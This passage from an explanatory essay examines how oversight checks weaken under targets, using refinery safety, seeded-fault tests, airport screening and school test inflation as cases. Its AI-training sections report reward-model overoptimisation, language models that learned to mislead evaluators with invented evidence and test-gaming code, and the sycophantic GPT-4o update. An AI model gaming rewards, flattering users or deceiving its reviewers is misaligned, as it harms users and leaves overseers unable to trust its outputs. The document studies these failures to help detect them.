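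Some evidence also suggests that the choice of bonus measures mattered directly. The refinery tracked whether staff completed the repairs and other actions that process safety reviews called for. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager said that it had fallen since BP dropped the measure from the bonus formula in 2003. That is one manager's explanation, and the budget was also under pressure at the time.

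The outside regulator, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, had a similar blind spot. It gave priority to workplaces with high injury rates. From 1995 until the explosion, it carried out no planned, comprehensive process safety inspections at oil refineries.

### The map filled in

The table covers four of the refinery's checks. The entries for cost and competing targets are partly inference from the Board's evidence.

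| Check | Faults it should catch | Evidence it relied on | Who bore the cost | Competing target | Who would notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge and alarm | Too much liquid in the tower | Instruments that technicians tested without written procedures | Maintenance budget | Lower maintenance spending | Operators, unless the false reading looked plausible |
| Reports of running outside limits | Repeated unsafe start-ups | Computer records, with no maximum level for the tower | Managers who would have to investigate | Start-ups on time | Nobody |
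| Safety review before start-up | Broken instruments, people too close to the unit | Signed checklists | The team starting the unit | Start-ups on time | Senior managers, if they missed the paperwork |
| Follow-up of audits and investigations | Known hazards still in place | Counts of completed actions | Each unit's budget | Cost cuts | Process safety staff, whose figures no longer affected bonuses |

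The reports on operating limits were most at risk, because they would have caused delay and extra work and nobody was waiting for them. The safety review before start-up was also at risk, and nobody carried it out on the day of the explosion. It would have required managers to confirm that everyone without a job to do in the area had left.

Consultants who surveyed the refinery a few months earlier had written that managers watched personal safety closely because it counted for or against them straight away. They found that saving money on equipment was more acceptable because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

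### Could anyone have drawn it beforehand?

That table is easy to fill in now because we know which tower overflowed, and so which four checks to pick. In 2004, a full map might have had hundreds of rows, many with worrying answers, because the refinery had 30 process units and handled between 1,500 and 2,000 changes a year. The Board's investigators also went through more than 30,000 documents after the disaster, and warnings are much easier to see when people are looking for them and know what happened.

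We can meet this objection fairly by allowing only facts that somebody at the refinery could have established before 23 March 2005. Most of the table meets that condition. The start-up records went back to 2000. Anyone could have discovered that the reporting feature was inactive by asking to see a report. Another tower in the same unit had overfilled in 1994, also with a misleading level gauge. A 2002 study had warned of "the potential for a major site incident" after more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years. Managers knew before the final start-up that the level gauge was malfunctioning.

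Nobody could have predicted from these documents that this tower would explode that spring. Process safety audits in 2001 and 2004 found problems across the site, but none of their findings mentioned the unit. The Baker Panel found that serious deviations from safe practice were tolerated at all five refineries, only one of which had a disaster on this scale. A map full of bad answers is therefore a poor predictor of accidents, but it does justify running a test. In this case, it would have been easy to pull the records of the last ten start-ups and see how high the liquid went.

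An organisation can also make its map harder to rewrite afterwards. It should date the map and keep the rows it judged safe, so that someone can later count the failures it missed as well as those it predicted. For each check, it should write down a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as "the level will stay within the gauge's range in at least nine of the next ten start-ups". It should also decide in advance how many anomalies will stop the work, because people find it harder to get used to an anomaly when they have already agreed on the limit. For example, after two high levels the unit might stay shut until an engineer from outside the team has explained them.

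The map should also show how often each test is due. BP's refinery at Cherry Point, in Washington State, reported almost no overdue inspections between 2000 and 2006, but the panel's consultants found that it tested its relief valves too rarely. The overdue count didn't reveal this because it only included tests whose scheduled date had passed.

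## Testing a check with known faults

Computers at Texas City recorded how high the liquid rose, but few checks leave such a record of what they missed. If the bank's reviewers find 30 forged payslips in a quarter, that count doesn't show whether they caught nearly all the forgeries or only half. The same is true of the food inspector's count.

An investigator can estimate how many faults a check misses by adding known faults, called seeded faults, to the workflow and counting how many the check finds. If she slips 50 forged payslips into the ordinary files and the reviewers find 34, their catch rate is about 68% for forgeries of that kind. If the reviewers also found 30 real forgeries that quarter, and caught them at the same rate, the files probably held about 30 / 0.68 = 44 real forgeries, of which about 14 got through.

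### Designing the test

A study of breast cancer screening is a good template. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), 50 of which showed cancer, into the routine work of a large Boston hospital over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were part of the study. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers.

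The seeded faults have to resemble the real ones, including those the check tends to miss. Some of the 50 cancers came from mammograms that an earlier reader had passed as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. A bank that seeded only forgeries its reviewers had already caught would leave out the harder kind. For example, reviewers might catch 95% of crude forgeries and 40% of skilled ones. If real forgeries are half crude and half skilled, the true catch rate is about 68%, but a test in which 80% of the forgeries are crude would give a rate of 84%.

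Reviewers can know that a test is running, but they should not know which cases belong to it. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and numbers, and no radiologist reported recognising one. Many professions instead rely on tests that people know they are taking. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) noted that analysts in every American crime laboratory know when they are taking a proficiency test, and it began sending its own analysts mock cases disguised as real ones. Whoever hands out the cases should not know which are seeded either, because a supervisor who knows may watch reviewers more closely on those cases.

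The investigator must also remove every seeded fault after the test. The hospital study blocked its seeded cases from official reports. At the bank, someone outside the review team should keep a list of the seeded files, stop each one after the reviewer's decision but before any money moves, and then confirm that all 50 have been removed. If the investigator can't guarantee removal, as with a defective part in a working refinery, she should run the test on a simulator or a copy of the system.

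The investigator should score misses and false alarms separately, because a reviewer who rejects every file catches every forgery but also rejects every genuine file. This is why half of the hospital's seeded cases were healthy. The investigator should also decide beforehand what counts as finding a fault. A reviewer who rejects a forged payslip because a signature is missing hasn't found the forgery, and one who asks for a second opinion hasn't passed or failed the file.

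### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Choosing how many faults to seed is harder, because people search differently when faults are common. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those at an airport checkpoint. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

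Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the result and attributed it to haste. After a long run of empty images, people answer "absent" so fast that they sometimes realise their mistake just after pressing the key. When participants could correct their previous answer, the miss rate for rare targets fell from 27% to 10%, no worse than for targets of medium frequency. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would trouble radiologists, who take much longer over each image.

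The hospital study suggests otherwise. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in other ways too, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole difference, though radiologists would probably try harder in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also point out that the chance to correct an answer does not remove the effect in more difficult searches.

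Two things can change when targets become rare. People may demand stronger evidence before they report one, or they may get worse at telling targets from harmless objects. False alarms help to distinguish these. In the hospital study, the false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of discrimination:

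d′ = z(share of faults found) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The hospital's figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists seem to have become both more reluctant to report a cancer and somewhat worse at recognising one. Eye-tracking studies may explain why they became worse at recognising cancers. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

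An investigator who seeds too many faults therefore raises the catch rate she is trying to measure. Chen and Howe added so many known targets to a simplified search task that the share of images with a target rose from 4% to 44%. Their volunteers found more targets than a system in which two people read every image, but they also raised more false alarms and were not convincingly better at telling images with a target from those without one.

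The hospital study raised the frequency of cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Its researchers thought this change was too small to matter, but it may have mattered. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If radiologists respond similarly, they may ordinarily miss more than 30% of cancers.

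Seeding faults at a low rate takes a long time. Suppose the bank wants to seed 100 forgeries without raising the share of faulty files from its usual 2% to more than 3%. The reviewers then have to read about 9,800 files. At 24 files a day each, one reviewer would need more than 400 working days, and a team of ten would need about eight weeks.

The rare-target effect is another possible explanation for a weak check. If the bank's lending improves and forgeries become rarer, the reviewers may miss a larger share of them even though nobody has changed a performance target.

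### How much a result can tell you

Chance alone can move a catch rate a long way in a small test. The usual 95% margin of error for a catch rate c, measured with n seeded faults, is

1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) / n)

When a check finds 34 of 50 seeded forgeries, the margin of error is 13 percentage points, so the true detection rate is plausibly between 55% and 81%. The estimate of 14 missed forgeries then becomes a range of roughly 7 to 25. The margin accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the seeded forgeries were easier to detect than real ones.

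Results for individuals are much less certain. In a team of ten, each reviewer would see about ten of the 100 seeded forgeries, and someone who finds nine of ten could have a true catch rate from about 60% to 98%. The hospital's radiologists saw only about eight seeded cases each. Evans and colleagues could not control which radiologist read which case, so they treated the whole practice as a single observer.

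The margin formula fails when reviewers find every seeded fault, because it then gives a margin of zero. The rule of three covers this case. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all n faults is (1 − m)^n, which drops to 5% when m is about 3/n. If reviewers find 50 faults out of 50, their miss rate could still be as high as 6%. The rule also applies to false alarms. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 89 disguised alcohol-free blood samples, and the Houston laboratory detected no alcohol in any of them. Its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.4%.

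To see whether a check has weakened, the investigator needs two measurements. The number of seeded faults for each, if she wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from rate a to rate b at the usual 5% significance level, is about

7.85 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²

Detecting a fall from 90% to 75% requires about 100 faults before the change and 100 after it. With 50 in each period, she would miss a fall of that size about half the time, so a result of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that the rate hasn't fallen. If she already knows the old rate precisely, about 40 faults in the later period are enough.

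A second reviewer may not make up for the first, because most people miss certain faults. If two people each catch 70% of faults and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%, but they catch fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found that in one kind of search, people missed a target on both viewings of 17.8% of displays, more than chance slips could explain. Two reviewers should therefore be tested together, on the same seeded faults.

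### Random audits

Seeding measures how well reviewers find the investigator's faults. To look for real ones, she can draw a random sample of files that the reviewers have passed and examine each in depth. If a share p of the passed files contains a missed fault, the chance that n samples include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The loan reviewer who spent ten minutes on each file missed 61% of faults, so about 1.2% of the files he passed were faulty. An audit of 50 of those files has a 46% chance of including a faulty one, and the bank would have to audit 244 to raise that chance to 95%. If the auditor also misses a fifth of faults, the bank would have to audit 305 for a 95% chance of finding one.

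A small audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence. Even if the reviewer approved every file unread, leaving the original 2% of files faulty, 50 randomly chosen files would all be sound 36% of the time. The formula also holds only if the files are drawn at random from everything the reviewer has passed, so 50 files from one branch will not reveal forgeries at another. The same arithmetic applies to random audits of the episodes used to train an AI model.

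### Results from airport screening

Airports have tested their security checks with planted faults in routine work and with surprise visits by outsiders. The first method, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener should report it, and the system then shows them whether they were right.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of projected threat images. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the threat looked artificial or because no terrorist would have put it there. They judged 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those in bags.

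Unrealistic images are probably easier to catch, so 88% is likely too high an estimate for real threats. This effect is limited, because even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have had to catch about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. The more serious doubts are that the realistic images may still contain cues nobody consciously notices, and that frequent projections may keep screeners more alert than rare real threats would.

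Covert tests gave much worse results in the United States, where people working for the government posed as passengers and carried prohibited items to checkpoints. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs those checkpoints, and the inspector general of its parent department tests them independently. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the miss rate among baggage screeners as high as 95%. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the TSA's acting director lost the post after failures came to light in June 2015. That September, the inspector general, John Roth, called results from eight airports "disappointing and troubling".

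Results were also poor in another round of tests in 2017. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, cited a source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time, and that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". Fox News reported this alongside a CBS figure of more than 70%.

These figures do not show that screening improved between 2015 and 2017, because the full results are classified and the testers may have set harder or easier tasks the second time. The figures also cannot be compared with the European 88%, because a covert test covers the whole checkpoint, including its machines and procedures, while a projected image tests only the person at the screen.

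Waiting times were a competing target. Roering (2015), a TSA official, told a Senate committee that they came first on the daily dashboard and that an excessive wait required an immediate report and corrective action. The local tests of whether officers could detect weapons did not count towards any performance measure. This fits the pattern of a check at risk, but nobody can say how much of the failure was caused by the pressure on waiting times without comparable detection rates from before that pressure began.

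### When the test becomes a target

A catch rate from seeded faults is itself a measure, and people respond to it once it has consequences. European rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their score for projected images falls below a minimum. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could start to look for the flaws in the projected images instead of for weapons. Their score would then rise while their ability to find real threats stayed the same or fell.

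Something similar can happen without any dishonesty. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the TSA's own covert tests. GAO (2019) found that some testers kept returning to the same airports, which made screeners more likely to recognise them. One TSA office later barred its testers from returning to an airport within a set period. A coordinator sometimes stood at the checkpoint during tests that local staff ran. In testimony that year, GAO (2019) noted that this may have warned screeners.

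In 2015 the TSA had already concluded that pass rates from one of its two testing programmes were "likely higher than actual" performance, according to a GAO finding that HSToday quoted. Managers still had some warning. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported that Roth told Congress the agency's internal tests had shown failures similar to those the inspector general found. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that staff had submitted nine weaknesses from covert tests to a new repair process since 2015, but that the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. The TSA introduced a new form of covert testing in 2020, after its own review found the older results too unreliable for national analysis.

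An investigator can test whether reviewers have learned to recognise seeded cases by showing them 40 pairs of faulty files, one real and one seeded in each, and asking which is seeded. Guessing would give about 20 correct answers, and 27 or more only about one time in fifty. This test is better than just asking reviewers whether they can tell, because they may be responding to a cue they can't name.

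She can also have someone new prepare a second batch, and ask reviewers from another bank, who have seen neither batch, to confirm that the two are equally hard. If her own reviewers catch 90% of the old batch and 65% of the new one, they have probably learned what the old forgeries look like. If the score on seeded faults rises but random audits of passed files still find as many missed faults as before, the reviewers have become better at catching seeded faults but not real ones. The bank should then retire the old batch and take its catch rate from the new one.

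## Comparing the target with a measure nobody is pursuing

The new batch of forgeries is useful to the bank because its reviewers haven't had a chance to learn it. An investigator who can't plant faults can apply the same idea by finding a second measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for improving. She then checks whether the two measures diverge once people start pursuing the first.

Suppose the town starts to reward its food inspectors for raising the share of restaurants that pass inspection, and in three years the pass rate climbs from 80% to 92%. Over the same years a university laboratory swabs worktops in randomly chosen kitchens for its own research, and the share of clean kitchens goes from 80% to 82%. The comparison rests on simple arithmetic:

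change in the target = real improvement + inflation + chance

change in the comparison = real improvement + chance

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the inflation, plus some random error. If both measures respond equally to better hygiene, inflation accounts for about 10 of the 12 points. A pass is now weaker evidence that a restaurant is clean, which may be because inspectors are overlooking dirt or because restaurants have learned to scrub on the day of a visit.

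### Choosing the comparison

The second measure has to track the same goal as the target. Hospital admissions for food poisoning would be a poor choice for the town, because many people get food poisoning from meals they make at home.

The comparison measure's errors also have to be independent of the target's. If the laboratory took its swabs during the inspector's visit, a kitchen that the staff had scrubbed that morning would look cleaner than usual on both measures.

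Nobody should gain or lose by the result, either. If the town began to fine restaurants over the swabs, restaurants would prepare for them too. For the same reason, an old validation study can't replace a current comparison. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) says that evidence of a school test's validity gathered while little depended on the scores does not justify using the test to hold schools to account. The method also works outside schools and kitchens. For example, investigators compare a car's emissions in the laboratory with its emissions on the road.

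Even a well-chosen comparison measure can diverge from the target for innocent reasons. Swabs detect bacteria but not mice, so if restaurants had got rid of their mice, the pass rate would rise but the swab results would not improve. The investigator can check for this by recalculating the pass rate from the cleanliness items alone. The two measures may also cover different people or places. If the laboratory's sample includes many new restaurants that the inspectors haven't reached, she should compare only the restaurants that both have visited. She should also find out whether the rules for either measure changed partway through.

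People tend to look for such reasons only when a gap surprises them. reardon, Ho and Min guarded against this in *Two Watches* (2026), which compared state and national school tests. They mixed cases with large gaps and cases with small ones, then searched the records for a change in the test without knowing which cases were which. They found a few changes, all in cases with large gaps.

### School tests in Kentucky and Texas

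In the 1990s several American states began to reward or penalise schools for their results on state tests. The federal government also ran the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils in each participating state. No teacher's pay depends on NAEP, and each pupil answers only some of its questions, so teachers have little reason or opportunity to prepare a class for it.

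The tests use different scales, so researchers convert gains into effect sizes:

effect size = (later average − earlier average) / standard deviation of the scores

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared NAEP with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), which pupils had to pass to graduate and which affected the evaluation of teachers and principals. For a sense of scale, they note that small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron had made a similar comparison in *The Validity of Gains on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). The Kentucky system rewarded or sanctioned schools largely according to changes in their scores.

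| Pupils | Years | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 4th-grade reading | 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Kentucky, 4th-grade maths | 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Kentucky, 8th-grade maths | 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Texas, 4th-grade reading, white pupils | 1994–98 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Texas, 4th-grade reading, Black and Hispanic pupils | 1994–98 | up to 0.49 | 0.15 |

A gain of 0.76 standard deviations in two years would lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 78th, but Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP did not rise. In maths, NAEP scores rose about a quarter as much as scores on the state test. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which Kentucky's teachers gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for the early gains than improved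 knowledge or skills.

Texas published the questions after each round of TAAS, and the next year's questions were similar, so pupils could gain marks by practising familiar types of question. Inflated scores can still reflect some real learning. Texan fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 in maths on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, which was well above the national gain but smaller than the gain on TAAS.

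The inflation mattered most for the gap between Black and white pupils, where the state most needed a working check. On NAEP, white fourth-graders in Texas scored a full standard deviation higher in reading than Black fourth-graders in 1998, and the gap had widened slightly since 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast. An official who relied on TAAS would have concluded that schools were closing the gap and seen less reason to step in. Klein and colleagues point out that inflation may not explain all of the narrowing, because some pupils got nearly every TAAS question right and the test couldn't measure how far ahead they were.

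### The reply that the tests measured different things

Texas built TAAS around its own curriculum, so its pupils could have learned what Texas wanted them to learn without doing much better on NAEP. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail. They asked how different "reading" and "math" could be in Texas from the rest of the country, which is reasonable but does not answer the objection. They also quoted the measurement researcher Robert Linn, who warned that diverging trends do not prove that NAEP is right.

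A smaller study by the same team is better evidence against the objection. About 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texan schools took three other tests, one in maths and two in science, a few weeks after TAAS. TAAS maths scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on the other maths test among individual pupils, but 0.02 among school averages. Yet the school averages on the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another, even between maths and science.

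It's hard to see how a difference in content could make two maths tests agree less than a maths test and a science test do. The pattern makes more sense if some schools prepared their pupils for TAAS much more than others, because preparation would raise a whole school's average. But with only 20 schools, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, and the researchers did not choose the schools to represent the state.

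Results from a college-readiness test support the same conclusion. Haney's *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* reports that passes on the TAAS graduation tests rose by 20% between 1994 and 1997, while the share of students who passed all three parts of the college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. Some of that fall could be due to a change in who took the college-readiness test.

A change in who is measured can also distort the unrewarded measure. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, and critics objected to the exclusion of pupils with disabilities from the test. Education Week (1999) reported on a review that judged the effect of the exclusions "modest" and found the rise "clearly significant" even in the worst case. Klein and colleagues thought growing exclusions might have inflated even the small NAEP gains in Texas.

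Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasted the Texas findings with an earlier study from the same organisation, which had praised the state's progress on NAEP. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they made different comparisons. The earlier study, by David Grissmer and colleagues, compared Texas with other states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP. Texas could therefore have had both good schools and inflated scores on its state test.

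Others accept that scores inflate but dispute the cause. *Source of Lake Wobegon* attributes the inflation to lax test security, whatever the stakes. Teachers in Texas gave TAAS to their own pupils, and there were documented cases of cheating in the state, so lax security may explain some of the gap. The comparison cannot identify the cause, because it shows only that the rewarded score has risen more than the unrewarded one. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, since outside invigilators would stop cheating but not keep teachers from drilling pupils on last year's questions.

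The gap is smaller in the newest figures. reardon and colleagues matched 628 two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, compared with 0.79 for Kentucky reading in the early 1990s. Between 2011 and 2013 the average gap was almost exactly zero. They don't attribute the faster rise in state scores to inflation alone, because state tests may also be closer to what schools teach.

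Their work also shows that a single case is easy to misread. The typical error in one state's two-year change on NAEP is about 0.045, nearly as large as the average gap, so a gap of 0.05 in one state over one period is weak evidence of inflation. A gap as large as Kentucky's is strong evidence that the scores have diverged, and so is a small gap that persists across hundreds of comparisons.

### Proxy and gold rewards in AI training

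NAEP is also an imperfect measure, because nobody can directly observe what pupils know. In experiments, AI researchers can define the true goal themselves and then see when pursuing a proxy stops serving it.

The usual experiments imitate reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model.

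Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which carried no reward. They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising:

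best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here R is the gain in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those the model would otherwise have produced. The coefficient α determines the early gains and β how quickly they fade. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.

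Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (both values are invented). With 1,000 answers to choose from, the KL divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43 and the gain R is 2.43 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.95. R peaks earlier, at d = α / (2β) = 2, which corresponds to about 147 answers and a gain of 1.00. With 60,000 answers, the gain drops to 0.66. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think 60,000 answers gave the best result.

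Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted after all the results were in. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gains held up longer. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers tend to be better, and continue to score longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

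The experiment is four years old and used models from the GPT-3 family, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate the proxy actively. They warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

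### Knowing when to stop

If the true score rises before it falls, a developer could try to stop optimising near the peak. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when that is possible. They trained simple agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, on proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on which worlds and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems.

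Their explanation treats every possible pattern of behaviour as a point in a room with flat walls. Training moves the agent in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the direction that raises the true reward fastest is less than 90 degrees away, the first stretch raises both. When the agent reaches a wall, it slides along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each new wall turns the path further from its original direction, so a decline in the true reward becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

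The developer can therefore stop optimising as soon as the true reward might be falling. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy. If the agent is moving at 50 degrees to the proxy, it is at most 80 degrees from the true reward, so the true reward is still rising. If the next wall turns the agent to 70 degrees, the angle to the true reward could be 100 degrees, and the developer should stop because the true reward might be falling.

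The rule provably avoids the decline, but it is pessimistic, so an agent that stops early may miss true reward that further training would have brought. Karwowski and colleagues found that stopping early helped more where the decline would have been larger. To use the rule in practice, the developer has to know the maximum angle between the proxy and a goal that nobody can write down. The developer can estimate that angle only by comparing the proxy with an independent measure of the goal.

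The latest work ties the stopping point to the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Allowing K to grow faster than log M risks over-optimising the proxy, and holding it well below log M wastes some of the feedback. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

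More feedback therefore raises the ceiling, but slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the ceiling by only about 41%, assuming every comparison is relevant to every prompt. The theory also assumes rewards follow a bell curve, so it does not address the heavy-tailed discrepancies that worried El-Mhamdi and Hoang. The gold standard is still a model, so the experiment can't show what happens when the people who supply the feedback are mistaken.

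### When people approve the wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that problem with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages, using reward models built from human judgments, and to write programs. A pilot study had shown that people usually checked code with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

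They then asked 45 people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The measure that training did not reward was the answers' actual correctness, which the researchers determined using readers with no time limit and, for programs, a full set of tests averaging 34 per problem.

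Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the model's training, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also got worse at spotting errors. In one version of the question task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. In the programming task, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points. Both comparisons cover only problems that the model got wrong before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the change.

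Unlike the loan reviewer, whose catch rate fell because he read faster, these evaluators had the same time limits and pay throughout. Their catch rate fell because training had changed the answers and programs they were checking. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote less readable programs that passed simple tests. Wen and colleagues had not asked for any of this. An AI system that oversells its work could weaken a reviewer in the same way, and investigators who looked only at the reviewer's diligence would find nothing wrong.

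The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to current systems. But a developer still can't tell from a rising approval rate whether answers are getting better or more persuasive. To find out, the developer needs to have experts judge a sample of answers slowly and keep their verdicts out of the training.

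### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to at the time. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published the following month, explains that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

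Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it, and it went ahead with the release.

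The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. The new reward signal and the A/B tests were both based on users' immediate reactions, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on both. The A/B tests were therefore not the independent confirmation they appeared to be, which helps explain why they carried so much weight. The automated evaluations could not make up for this, because none of them tested for sycophancy.

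The testers' impression was the closest thing OpenAI had to an unrewarded measure, because the model had not been trained to please them. But it wasn't quantified, and it didn't identify what was wrong. If a team decides by counting favourable results, any two measures that miss the same fault will outweigh such a warning. The team should instead ask what each measure could have missed, and count measures that would miss the same fault as one.

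A tester's unease shouldn't always stop a release. Testers raise false alarms, and one bad update can't show how often they feel uneasy about good ones. A developer could find out by having testers record a verdict before they see any other results, then comparing those verdicts months later with how each update turned out. In this case, a short delay to question the testers would have done little harm to a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million users a week.

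## Signs of decline in ordinary records

Many organisations have neither a second measure nor a batch of seeded faults, but they keep records of their checks. The bank's computer system, for example, stores when each reviewer opened and closed a file, what he decided and what he wrote. An investigator can search such records for signs of decline without disturbing anyone's work. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so she needs to know what to check next.

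| Sign | Innocent explanation | Further look |
|---|---|---|
| Values pile up just inside a threshold | Staff really finish the work in time, or they round their figures | Compare the times with a record that nobody types in by hand |
| Reviews get shorter | Better software or simpler cases | Compare cases of the same kind, and time the steps that haven't changed |
| Reviewers raise fewer objections per case | The work has fewer faults | Seed faults, or re-inspect cases that passed |
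| More comments are identical | A standard phrase suits a common situation | Check whether the comment is true of each case |
| Records are missing | A new computer system or a merger | See whether the gaps cluster in late cases or in one team |
| Work moves outside the measured category | The new route suits those cases better | Count all the cases together, and follow the moved ones to their outcome |

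All six signs need a baseline, either from before the target came in or from a team that has no target.

### Review times, comments and gaps

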